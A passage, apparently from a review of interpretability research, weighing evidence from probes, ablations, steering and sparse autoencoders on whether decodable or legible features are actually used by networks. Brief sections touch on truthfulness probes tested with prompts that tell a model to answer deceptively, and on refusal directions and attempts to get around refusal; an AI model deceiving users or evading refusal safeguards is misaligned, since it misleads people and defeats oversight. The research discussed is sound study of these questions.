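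### Easy and hard features in the same network

The planted features in these datasets differ in frequency, but none is more complicated than another. To find out whether simple features crowd out complex ones, researchers need a network that computes both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to report two independent features of each list:

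- The easy feature was the value of a single input.
- The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

The trained network got both features right on every new example. For each feature, its last layer before the output only had to supply the information for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in that layer they could predict from each feature alone. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

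A method that follows variance will therefore find the easy feature first. When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which it needed at least four components to recover. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even smaller components. By the same arithmetic, a reconstruction of this layer could lose the hard feature completely and still have an explained variance of about 0.95, even though the network would then fail at half its task.

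Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both", or by checking "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the activations, so the variance is spread over intermediate steps. Counting all patterns of the relevant inputs and also training the hard feature first eliminated the gap.

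Features present in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly.

The preference for simple features was common but not universal. Transformers trained on letter sequences showed it at the layer just before the output, but in transformers trained on nested brackets, nesting depth dominated an earlier part of the network. Some image networks devoted the most variance to colour, the easiest feature, while ResNet, a widely used design, favoured shape, the hardest. In the small networks, combining one common training method with dropout produced a slight preference for the hard feature. Researchers therefore can't use complexity to predict which features will dominate a given network.

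Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that SAEs inherit the bias, because the SAE training objective rewards reproducing variance. The experiments with planted features make this plausible, since the SAEs missed the features that contributed least to the variance. One could test this directly by training SAEs on networks that compute known easy and hard features and checking which of these the SAEs recover.

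In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the strongest signals and neglect weaker ones that also matter. The problem would be worse if the strongest signals were also the easiest to interpret, as they were in the small network. A researcher who reported that this network used the easy feature would be right, but would be wrong to conclude that it did nothing else.

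The researchers confirmed that both features mattered by changing the activations directly. Moving an activation along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one, because the network represented it with less variance. But the researchers already knew which two features to look for. In a real network, researchers usually choose what to change with tools that favor high-variance features, so an intervention can confirm that a feature they found matters without revealing the ones they missed.

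## Interventions that test whether a predictive feature is used

Lampinen and colleagues knew that their network needed both features because they designed the task to require both. Researchers can't assume this about a feature that a probe finds in an ordinary language model. The probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the network uses that information only if removing it would change the network's output.

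Researchers test for use by changing the activations while the network runs. To ablate a feature, they can subtract the part of an activation x that lies along the feature's direction w, where w has length 1:

x′ = x − (w·x)w

In steering, they add more of the feature, with a setting the strength:

x′ = x + aw

If ablating a direction damages the output, the network was relying on something in that direction. If steering along the direction shifts the output as expected, the later layers respond to it, although steering may change the activations more than any real text does.

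Several studies found that intervening on decodable information often had little or no effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, distances within the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked the network's access to the last open bracket. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ablating decodable variables in a network for Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles often had about as little effect as random controls. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8 of a language model, but changing it there had no effect. The same change did have an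 effect in the second half of the network. That study covers one model and 28 base conversations.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Ablating one direction may not remove a property, because other directions can carry it too. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore removed directions in rounds. In each round, they trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the probe used. They stopped when a new probe's accuracy was within one point of that from always giving the most common answer. They then passed the resulting activations to the final step of BERT, which predicts a word at each position.

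Removing hundreds of directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so as a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. With no directions removed, word prediction was 94% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
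| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable but unused information. Probes identified them with accuracy far above the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet word prediction improved very slightly without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already processed this information in earlier layers. Removing the other properties reduced word-prediction accuracy. When the researchers restored the missing property and retrained the last step, accuracy mostly recovered, so the drop came largely from losing that property. For grammatical relations, however, accuracy recovered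 to only 74%.

The paper concludes that probe accuracy is unrelated to importance. Across these six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction when a property is removed is about −0.09. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how importance is measured. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. If importance is measured as the damage beyond that of the random control, the correlation rises to about 0.58, which is also compatible with chance. The experiment shows that a property can be easy to decode and unused, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

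Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the input. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, but the words were visible for the results in the table. When the researchers hid them, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

### Image units that respond to one class

Researchers had already debated the same question about image networks, where some units fire mostly for one class, such as dogs. Such units are easy to describe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

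(m₁ − m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average activation on its strongest class and m₂ its average on all the others. A unit that fires equally for every class scores 0, and one that fires for a single class scores 1. Class selectivity measures how narrowly a unit fires, unlike probe selectivity, which compares a probe with a control on random labels.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, class selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the drop in performance. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network for ImageNet, selective units were no more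 important than the others. They caution that they tested selectivity only for whole classes, so units that respond to simpler features may behave differently.

Measuring only overall accuracy can miss the effect of removing a specialised unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that individual units were more important than random directions for particular classes, but only slightly more important overall. A dog unit, for example, might be essential for recognising dogs but barely affect average accuracy over a thousand classes.

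Ablating single units also has a basic limitation. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them changes little, even if the job is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this by changing how networks learn. They trained networks to minimise

classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Discouraging them raised the accuracy of one network on Tiny ImageNet by more than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also measured selectivity in combinations of units and found that it had fallen there too, so it had not merely shifted from single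 units to combinations.

These networks classified images well with few of the units that people find easiest to describe. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it learns. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters early in training. Leavitt and Morcos also cite language experiments in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. The ablation results are mixed, so narrow firing alone doesn't show that a unit is important.

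### Why the best detector may be a poor way to steer

A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept because it cancels out noise. Suppose a concept raises the first of two numbers in an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both numbers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A probe that reads only the first number classifies 69% of balanced examples correctly. A probe that computes

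first number − 0.8 × second number

gets 80% right, because the second number helps it subtract the noise. But steering along the probe's direction would push the second number down, which has nothing to do with the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions ranging from the simple difference between average activations with and without the concept to a direction adjusted for noise, as in the example. They compared how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment and how well it steered the model. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Otherwise, a direction could have seemed better at steering only because it was applied more strongly.

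In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference than the best direction for detection was. The exact optimum for steering was less stable and changed with the texts and the method. The directions came from a formula, so the result may not fully apply to probes trained in the usual way.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied trained probes and broke down the effect of a small push into three factors:

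effect on the concept ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much a push in that direction changes the output, regardless of what the change is. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability the model already gives to words for the concept. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001, so a push then has little effect. Alignment is the correlation between the change in the output and the words for the concept. When it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

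In experiments on 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of intervening on a direction by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. All three factors vary with the text, so intervening on the same direction can have a strong effect in one sentence and almost none in another.

Shafran and Geva found that trained probes often pointed in low-capacity directions. When they restricted probes to the highest-capacity directions, the probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but their steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Choosing between the two kinds of probe by accuracy alone would therefore favor the ones that steer less well.

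### Separating what a probe reads from what the model uses

Even when a probe's direction as a whole affects the output, parts of it may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the direction of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the 16,384 latents of an SAE. They ranked the latents by how closely each matched the probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with the 0.6 expected by chance.

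The researchers then ablated groups of latents on prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. With 16 latents per group, ablating latents from both lists changed 13% of answers, ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random latents changed 1%. Ablating larger groups from both lists changed up to 27%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was smaller (12% versus 8.5%).

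The study's design explains part of this gap, because latents chosen for the model's sensitivity to them should have larger effects. The latents that ranked highly only for the probe still had much larger effects than random ones. The probe ranking also ignored how strongly each latent fired, and a latent that closely matches the probe but never fires cannot affect the probe or the model. When Tiwari and colleagues took firing strength into account, the probe's top 16 latents changed 17.6% of answers. Some of the apparent gap between what the probe reads and what the model uses therefore came from a crude method of identifying what the probe reads.

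More accurate probes may also be more likely to find something the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predicted when models would give in and change their answers. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was clearly better than chance. Ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three ablations are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that some failed interventions start from weak probes.

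### Ten name-detecting features

The studies so far mostly compare directions, but *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared individual SAE latents by how narrowly they fired and how much they affected the model's answers. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some latents in a 1,024-latent SAE trained on 2,000 such prompts fired strongly when a particular name was the right answer and weakly when the same name was the giver.

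Munigety took the ten most striking latents and divided each one's average activation in the first case by its average in the second, which gave ratios from 5 to 322. Ablating a latent reduced the model's preference for the correct name, initially about 3.7, by 0.30 to 1.16 and hardly affected prompts about other names. The correlation between the ratio and this reduction was −0.56, so the latents that fired most narrowly tended to have smaller effects.

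With only ten latents, a correlation of −0.56 has a p-value of about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The correlation also depends heavily on the latents for "Sid" and "Eve", which have extreme ratios. Without them, it is about −0.24. The paper says that the three narrowest latents have the three smallest effects, but its table contradicts this, because the latent for "Dan" has the third-smallest effect and the lowest ratio. The data don't support the idea that narrower firing means greater importance, but they are too weak to establish the opposite.

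Other results from the same experiment don't depend on this correlation. Ablating 15 of these latents at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so it must have had other ways to find the name. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the ten latents still fired reliably, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A test that recorded only whether the latents fired would have missed most of this change.

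Choosing latents by how narrowly they fire also affected which ones Munigety found. On names absent from the SAE's training prompts, none of the original ten latents was the most active. Three latents that the selection procedure had passed over were most active instead, and each responded to several names rather than one.

### Do better label scores mean better steering?

The experiments on probes and names do not show whether label scores predict causal usefulness. Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 SAEs of five designs, trained on three language models. A language model gave steered text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

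The researchers ranked the SAEs by label score and by steering score, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The link was stronger for SAEs with few active latents per token. Tau was 0.54 at about 50 active latents and −0.22 at about 520, though each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs.

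Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. An SAE's percentage gain from this selection had little correlation with its label score (tau = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07).

This result doesn't show that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective latents, as the paper concludes. The same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, and SAEs with higher label scores tended to start with higher steering scores. They could therefore have gained less in percentage terms and still steered better after selection. The analysis also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether latents with good descriptions steer better than other latents in the same SAE. A label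 score only weakly predicts how well an SAE steers, and it doesn't predict how much an SAE will benefit from choosing latents by their effects.

### Two features for "green"

Features with nearly the same description can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example from Anthropic's interpretability research. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Both fired on similar texts and directly raised the probability of words related to green, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red" while suppressing the other did nothing.

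The researchers explained the difference by looking at which later features each one influenced. The effective feature led to others for naming colours, including one for the word "green", while the ineffective one led to features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. They then asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature, which had seemed unused, changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue, so the model needed that feature for this question.

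To test whether these connections help in general, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the connections to later features improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature directly promoted improved it to 0.355.

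The examples that researchers normally use to describe a feature were barely better than guessing for identifying which feature mattered. Goel and colleagues chose groups in which descriptions were bound to be unhelpful, so the result doesn't show how often descriptions mislead. They tested only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Even with all the information, Claude's rankings were far from perfect.

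### When an ablation leaves the information in place

Ablations that have no effect can also be misleading. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two numbers. Suppose an activation stores the same yes-or-no answer y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the answer from the second copy. If the network also reads the second copy, its output won't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network never needed the answer.

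Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), combining permutations, and counting open brackets. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The ablation had not removed the information, so its effect on the output could not show whether the network needed that information.

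Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Two pretrained language models adapted to the parity task lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance.

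These results show that single-direction ablations can miss information that a network depends on. They are weaker evidence on whether networks use most of what probes can read. In Jiang's tasks, the probe looked for the answer that the network had to give, and in most of the parity and permutation networks it looked at the last layer. But a model may carry other information, such as phrase boundaries or a user's expertise, without needing it to predict the next word.

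The method also has limits. It removes only information that linear probes can read, and a network might still use the same information in a more complicated form. In the adapted language models, probes could usually still read some of the answer when the procedure stopped. In bracket counting, the procedure removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing that many at random was already very damaging.

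An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is therefore convincing evidence that a feature is unused only if a newly trained probe also fails to find the feature in the altered activations. The ablation of phrase boundaries in BERT passes this test for linear probes. Jiang's result is also a reason for caution about the older experiments on image units, which removed one unit at a time.

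### Causal effects and legibility

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out which conclusions each kind of evidence allows. If activations predict when a model will refuse a request, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the intervention has this effect under the conditions they tested. They can't conclude that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to get around it.

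An intervention can therefore correct one error in predictive scores, that of treating a decodable property as one the model uses, but it can't show that anyone understands the feature. The reputation latent that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, for example, has a clear effect but no simple description. And a researcher who tested the "green" features only on the question about grass would have known how each one affected that answer and still misunderstood the second feature.

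Some directions with strong effects may not have a stable description. Shafran and Geva calculated, for each of several texts, the direction that would most increase the probability of words for a concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were almost at right angles to each other. They became more similar in later layers, but their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. A researcher who selected directions only for their effects could get a different one for every text.

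## Task-selected parts compared with random samples

Shafran and Geva's results suggest that a part chosen for its effect can be hard to describe. Other researchers, however, report that the parts they pick for a task are easy to read. We can infer little about the rest of the network from their finding unless someone also rates the parts that nobody picked.

An invented example shows how much the choice of units matters. Researchers choose 50 of a network's 1,000 units for their effect on a task and find that 45, or 90%, are legible. Of the other 950, 190 are legible, or 20%. Suppose the 50 chosen units carry 40% of the total effect on the task, and the effect within each group is spread evenly across its units.

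| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the chosen units is legible? | 45 ÷ 50 | 90% |
| What share of all units is legible? | (45 + 190) ÷ 1,000 | 23.5% |
| What share of the effect on the task comes from legible units? | 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.20 | 48% |

All three answers are correct, but reporting the 90% as the answer to the second or third question overstates how understandable the model is. The 48% is the least certain because it depends on how the effect is spread across units. If the five illegible units among the chosen 50 carried half of that group's effect, the 48% would drop to 32%. It also assumes that effects add up, which fails when units can substitute for one another. The 90% is the only figure that researchers can calculate without looking at the other 950 units.

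### Ratings inside and outside a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to describe SAE latents and neurons and rate each one's interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random latents 52.8. Latents from circuits for grammatical agreement averaged 62.3, and latents from a circuit that classifies biographies by profession averaged 81.5.

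Selection therefore added about 10 points on one task and 29 on the other. Switching from random neurons to random latents added only 20 points in the second case. A researcher who compared only the biography latents with random neurons would find a 49-point improvement and might credit all of it to the SAE, although more than half came from choosing latents for the task.

The raters used the same scale throughout, so this is the second fault, in which a usable measure is applied to an unrepresentative group. Marks and colleagues caution that their choice of annotators influenced the results.

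### Networks with few connections

Circuits in ordinary networks are often too large to understand. To try to get smaller ones, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

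The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave a switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. They then trained the switches to keep the task error low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The target error was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

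At a given level of error, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense network that predicted code equally well. The network still did the task when the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, and did it badly when they ablated only the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to where the string has to close. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket detector's output over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Predicting a new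 error is much stronger evidence of understanding than a high label score.

However, the researchers were selective at three points. They designed the tasks to be simple, pruned the network to the parts each task needed, and then examined by hand the circuits for three tasks "chosen for their apparent simplicity". Even in the circuit for quotation marks, only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without data from the task.

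A footnote in the paper describes randomly selected nodes outside the circuits as somewhat interpretable. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, is less positive in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that also calls for stronger metrics, writing that randomly selected neurons or connections are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the isolated circuits. Neither remark is quantified, but Gao's deserves some weight because it is a concession about Gao's own work.

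### Weights drawn at random from the same network

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports measurements of individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew nonzero weights at random from the layers that contain the neurons in four networks, one of them from Gao and colleagues. For each weight, they set it to zero, found where in a text the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

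They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule holds:

recovery = 1 − (E_rule − E₀) ÷ (E_removed − E₀)

Here E₀ is the network's normal prediction error, E_removed is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and E_rule is the error with the weight restored where the rule holds. A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where the rule holds undoes at least 75% of the increase in error caused by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules that succeed by being very broad.

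The table gives the percentage of weights that passed. For the last column, a weight's average score over ten new samples of text had to pass and be reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

| Network | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Small story model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
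| Small story model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the working weights in Gao and colleagues' network failed the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse networks passed. Choosing weights by their effect therefore raises the legible share, although noise may explain part of the difference, because it makes weights that barely affect the output hard to score.

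The 15% is probably too low, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and so can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". The rate also depends on which language model writes the rules. It varied by up to about 30 percentage points on the less strict tests, although the order of the networks stayed the same. However, a rule that passes describes when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not rate the weights in Gao and colleagues' circuits separately, so their results don't directly test Gao's remark.

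They also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse networks have explanations, because a weight of zero does nothing and is trivial to understand. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, the total explained is 99.15%. This count is correct, but it would be 99% even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

### Pruning first and interpreting later

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) build their method around selecting relevant features. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, they argue that describing randomly drawn features wastes money on ones that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. They studied Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B using cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries similar to SAEs except that each feature can write to several later layers. The two tasks were completing a sentence with the right name and completing the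 documentation of a Python function.

For each prompt, they also ran a corrupted version and compared the two. The relevance of a feature at a given token is

relevance = Σ (Δa × w_s) · g_s

where Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two versions, w_s is what the feature writes at a later site s for each unit of activation, and g_s is how quickly the task measure changes with the activation at that site. The sum runs over all the sites. They kept the K features with the largest scores for each prompt. A second method, FAP-Synergy, also promotes features near the cut-off that have more effect together with the selected features than they do separately.

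On the name task, the top 100 features reproduced the model's output about as closely as 4,000 random features active on the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues then tested how well a language model could describe the selected features. One of their scores, clarity, measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than control texts do. With K = 50 on the documentation task in Llama, FAP-Synergy scored 0.765 on clarity, compared with 0.710 to 0.733 for three other selection methods.

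The researchers hypothesized that task-relevant features are more interpretable than features in general. They say they quantify this, but their tables compare only ways of selecting relevant features. They used random features to judge how well the selected features reproduce the model's output, but never had the random features described. They estimate that describing and scoring a feature costs about $0.0235, so a control group of 200 random features would have cost less than $5.

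A result from Chen and colleagues gives the hypothesis some indirect support. When they raised K from 50 to 100, clarity with the basic relevance score fell from 0.733 to 0.631. The top 100 features include the top 50, so the added features must have scored lower on average, at about 0.53 if the number of distinct features doubled. Legibility therefore seems to decline with relevance even among features in the top 100.

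The most legible selection, the 50 features chosen by FAP-Synergy on the name task in Llama, had a clarity of 0.770 but restored only 30% of the model's preference for the right name. A selection of 800 features restored 76%, but the study doesn't report clarity at that size.

Some of the discarded features were also interpretable. One, which fires on the "and" between two people's names, was in the top 100 for one prompt but not in the top 50. Chen and colleagues give it as an example of useful structure lost by pruning too many features.

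They also acknowledge that describing and scoring features one at a time can miss what the features do together. In Llama, one feature detects tokens that start with J and a later one detects given names. Their combined effect is larger than their separate effects would suggest, apparently because the first strengthens the second on names such as "Jacob". A reader with only the two labels would not learn this, yet an average clarity score would count both features as well described. Sampling features at random would not fix this problem.

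### Training an SAE on prediction-relevant activations

PIE selects from a dictionary that already exists. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, apply relevance earlier, when they choose which activations to train the SAE on. For each token, they scored nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B:

relevance of layer l = h_l · ∇J

where h_l is the activation at that layer and ∇J is the gradient of the log probability of the next token with respect to h_l. The score estimates how much that log probability would fall if h_l were zero. They took the activation from the highest-scoring layer for each token and trained a single SAE with 16,384 latents on the results.

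OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how consistent the examples for each latent were, from 1 to 5. ScopeSAE averaged 4.44, and the three nearest alternatives averaged 4.15 to 4.25. Each average comes from 100 latents, and the paper gives no error bars. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 0.19 gap between 4.44 and 4.25 has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. ScopeSAE also came first at every other sparsity level tested, which makes chance less likely.

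Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 latents at random from those that fired strongly enough and in at least four contexts. This filter left 5,319 latents for ScopeSAE, about a third of the total, and 2,916 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The paper calls them "interpretable features", although the filter tests only how strongly and how often they fire. The rating of 4.44 therefore describes only about a third of ScopeSAE's dictionary.

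To test steering, the researchers found latents that fired more on helpful or on harmful responses. GPT-4o preferred the steered response to the original 62.5% of the time when they amplified helpful latents and 35.0% when they suppressed them. For harmful latents, it preferred the steered response 35.7% of the time after amplification and 62.9% after suppression. ScopeSAE was the only SAE with all four results in the expected direction. With an ordinary TopK SAE, amplifying helpful latents produced a better response only 26% of the time.

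The comparison may favour ScopeSAE, because the team used the same steering strength for every SAE, whereas Sadeghi and Becker equalised how much steering disturbed the model. Doubling the strength cut ScopeSAE's success rate for amplifying helpful latents from 62.5% to 17.5%.

Zeng and colleagues tested how what their SAE discards affects prediction, but not whether anyone could interpret it. Replacing the model's activations with ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the error in predicting the next token by 0.20. They split the discarded part of each activation into a component along the gradient and a remainder. Adding the remainder back raised the error by 0.33, so they concluded that the SAE improves prediction by removing the remainder.

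The part that ScopeSAE discards still matters for understanding the model. Its reconstruction error was nearly twice that of the TopK SAE (0.24 versus 0.13). The improvement in prediction came entirely from tokens that the original model already predicted correctly, while prediction error rose by 0.14 on tokens it got wrong. The reconstructions seem to make the model more confident in its existing predictions, so an explanation based on them could leave out whatever made the original model less certain.

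### Better features or easier ones?

Selecting by relevance may find better features, in which case their higher legibility would not overstate how understandable the network is. A random sample of latents represents the dictionary, which can differ from the network. In the experiments with artificial data, SAEs learned many latents that matched no true feature. If such latents have little effect and no clear meaning, a random sample would make the network look less legible than it is, and leaving them out would give a more accurate picture. The large gap between selected and random features in PIE is consistent with this explanation, as are ScopeSAE's steering results.

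The choice of task could also explain much of the gap. Researchers tend to study tasks they can state in a sentence, and the features relevant to those tasks are likely to involve things people have words for, such as names, professions and quotation marks. In Marks and colleagues' ratings, selection helped about three times as much for professions as for grammar. This objection applies less to ScopeSAE, and to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's grouping of weights by effect, because both use relevance to predicting text in general.

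Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people rate selected and discarded features without knowing which are which. They would need to match the two groups on how often and how strongly the features fire, and include tasks that weren't chosen for being simple. If the selected features were still easier to understand, relevance itself would be the more likely reason. Neither PIE nor ScopeSAE includes such a comparison.

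### What a random sample can show

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early study of SAEs on a small language model, Bricken and colleagues had people rate features. Several later teams modelled their ratings on that work. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found the latents significantly more interpretable. Because both groups were chosen at random, the result can't be due to picking the best examples.

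These samples are usually small. If a proportion p of the latents in a random sample of n are legible, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a random sample of 200 latents and p near one half, the 95% margin of error is 7 percentage points either way. It is 18 points for 30 latents, 10 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. A sample of 200 is about as informative for a dictionary of a million latents as for one of 16,000. It is large enough to distinguish 90% from 23.5%, but not to rank two SAEs that differ by a few points.

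*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had raters judge 150 latents from one model and 192 from another, divided between two SAE designs. The raters mostly didn't know which design each latent came from. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters, who also didn't know the design, rated latents from three designs about equally interpretable. Similar ratings in samples of this size don't rule out a moderate difference between designs.

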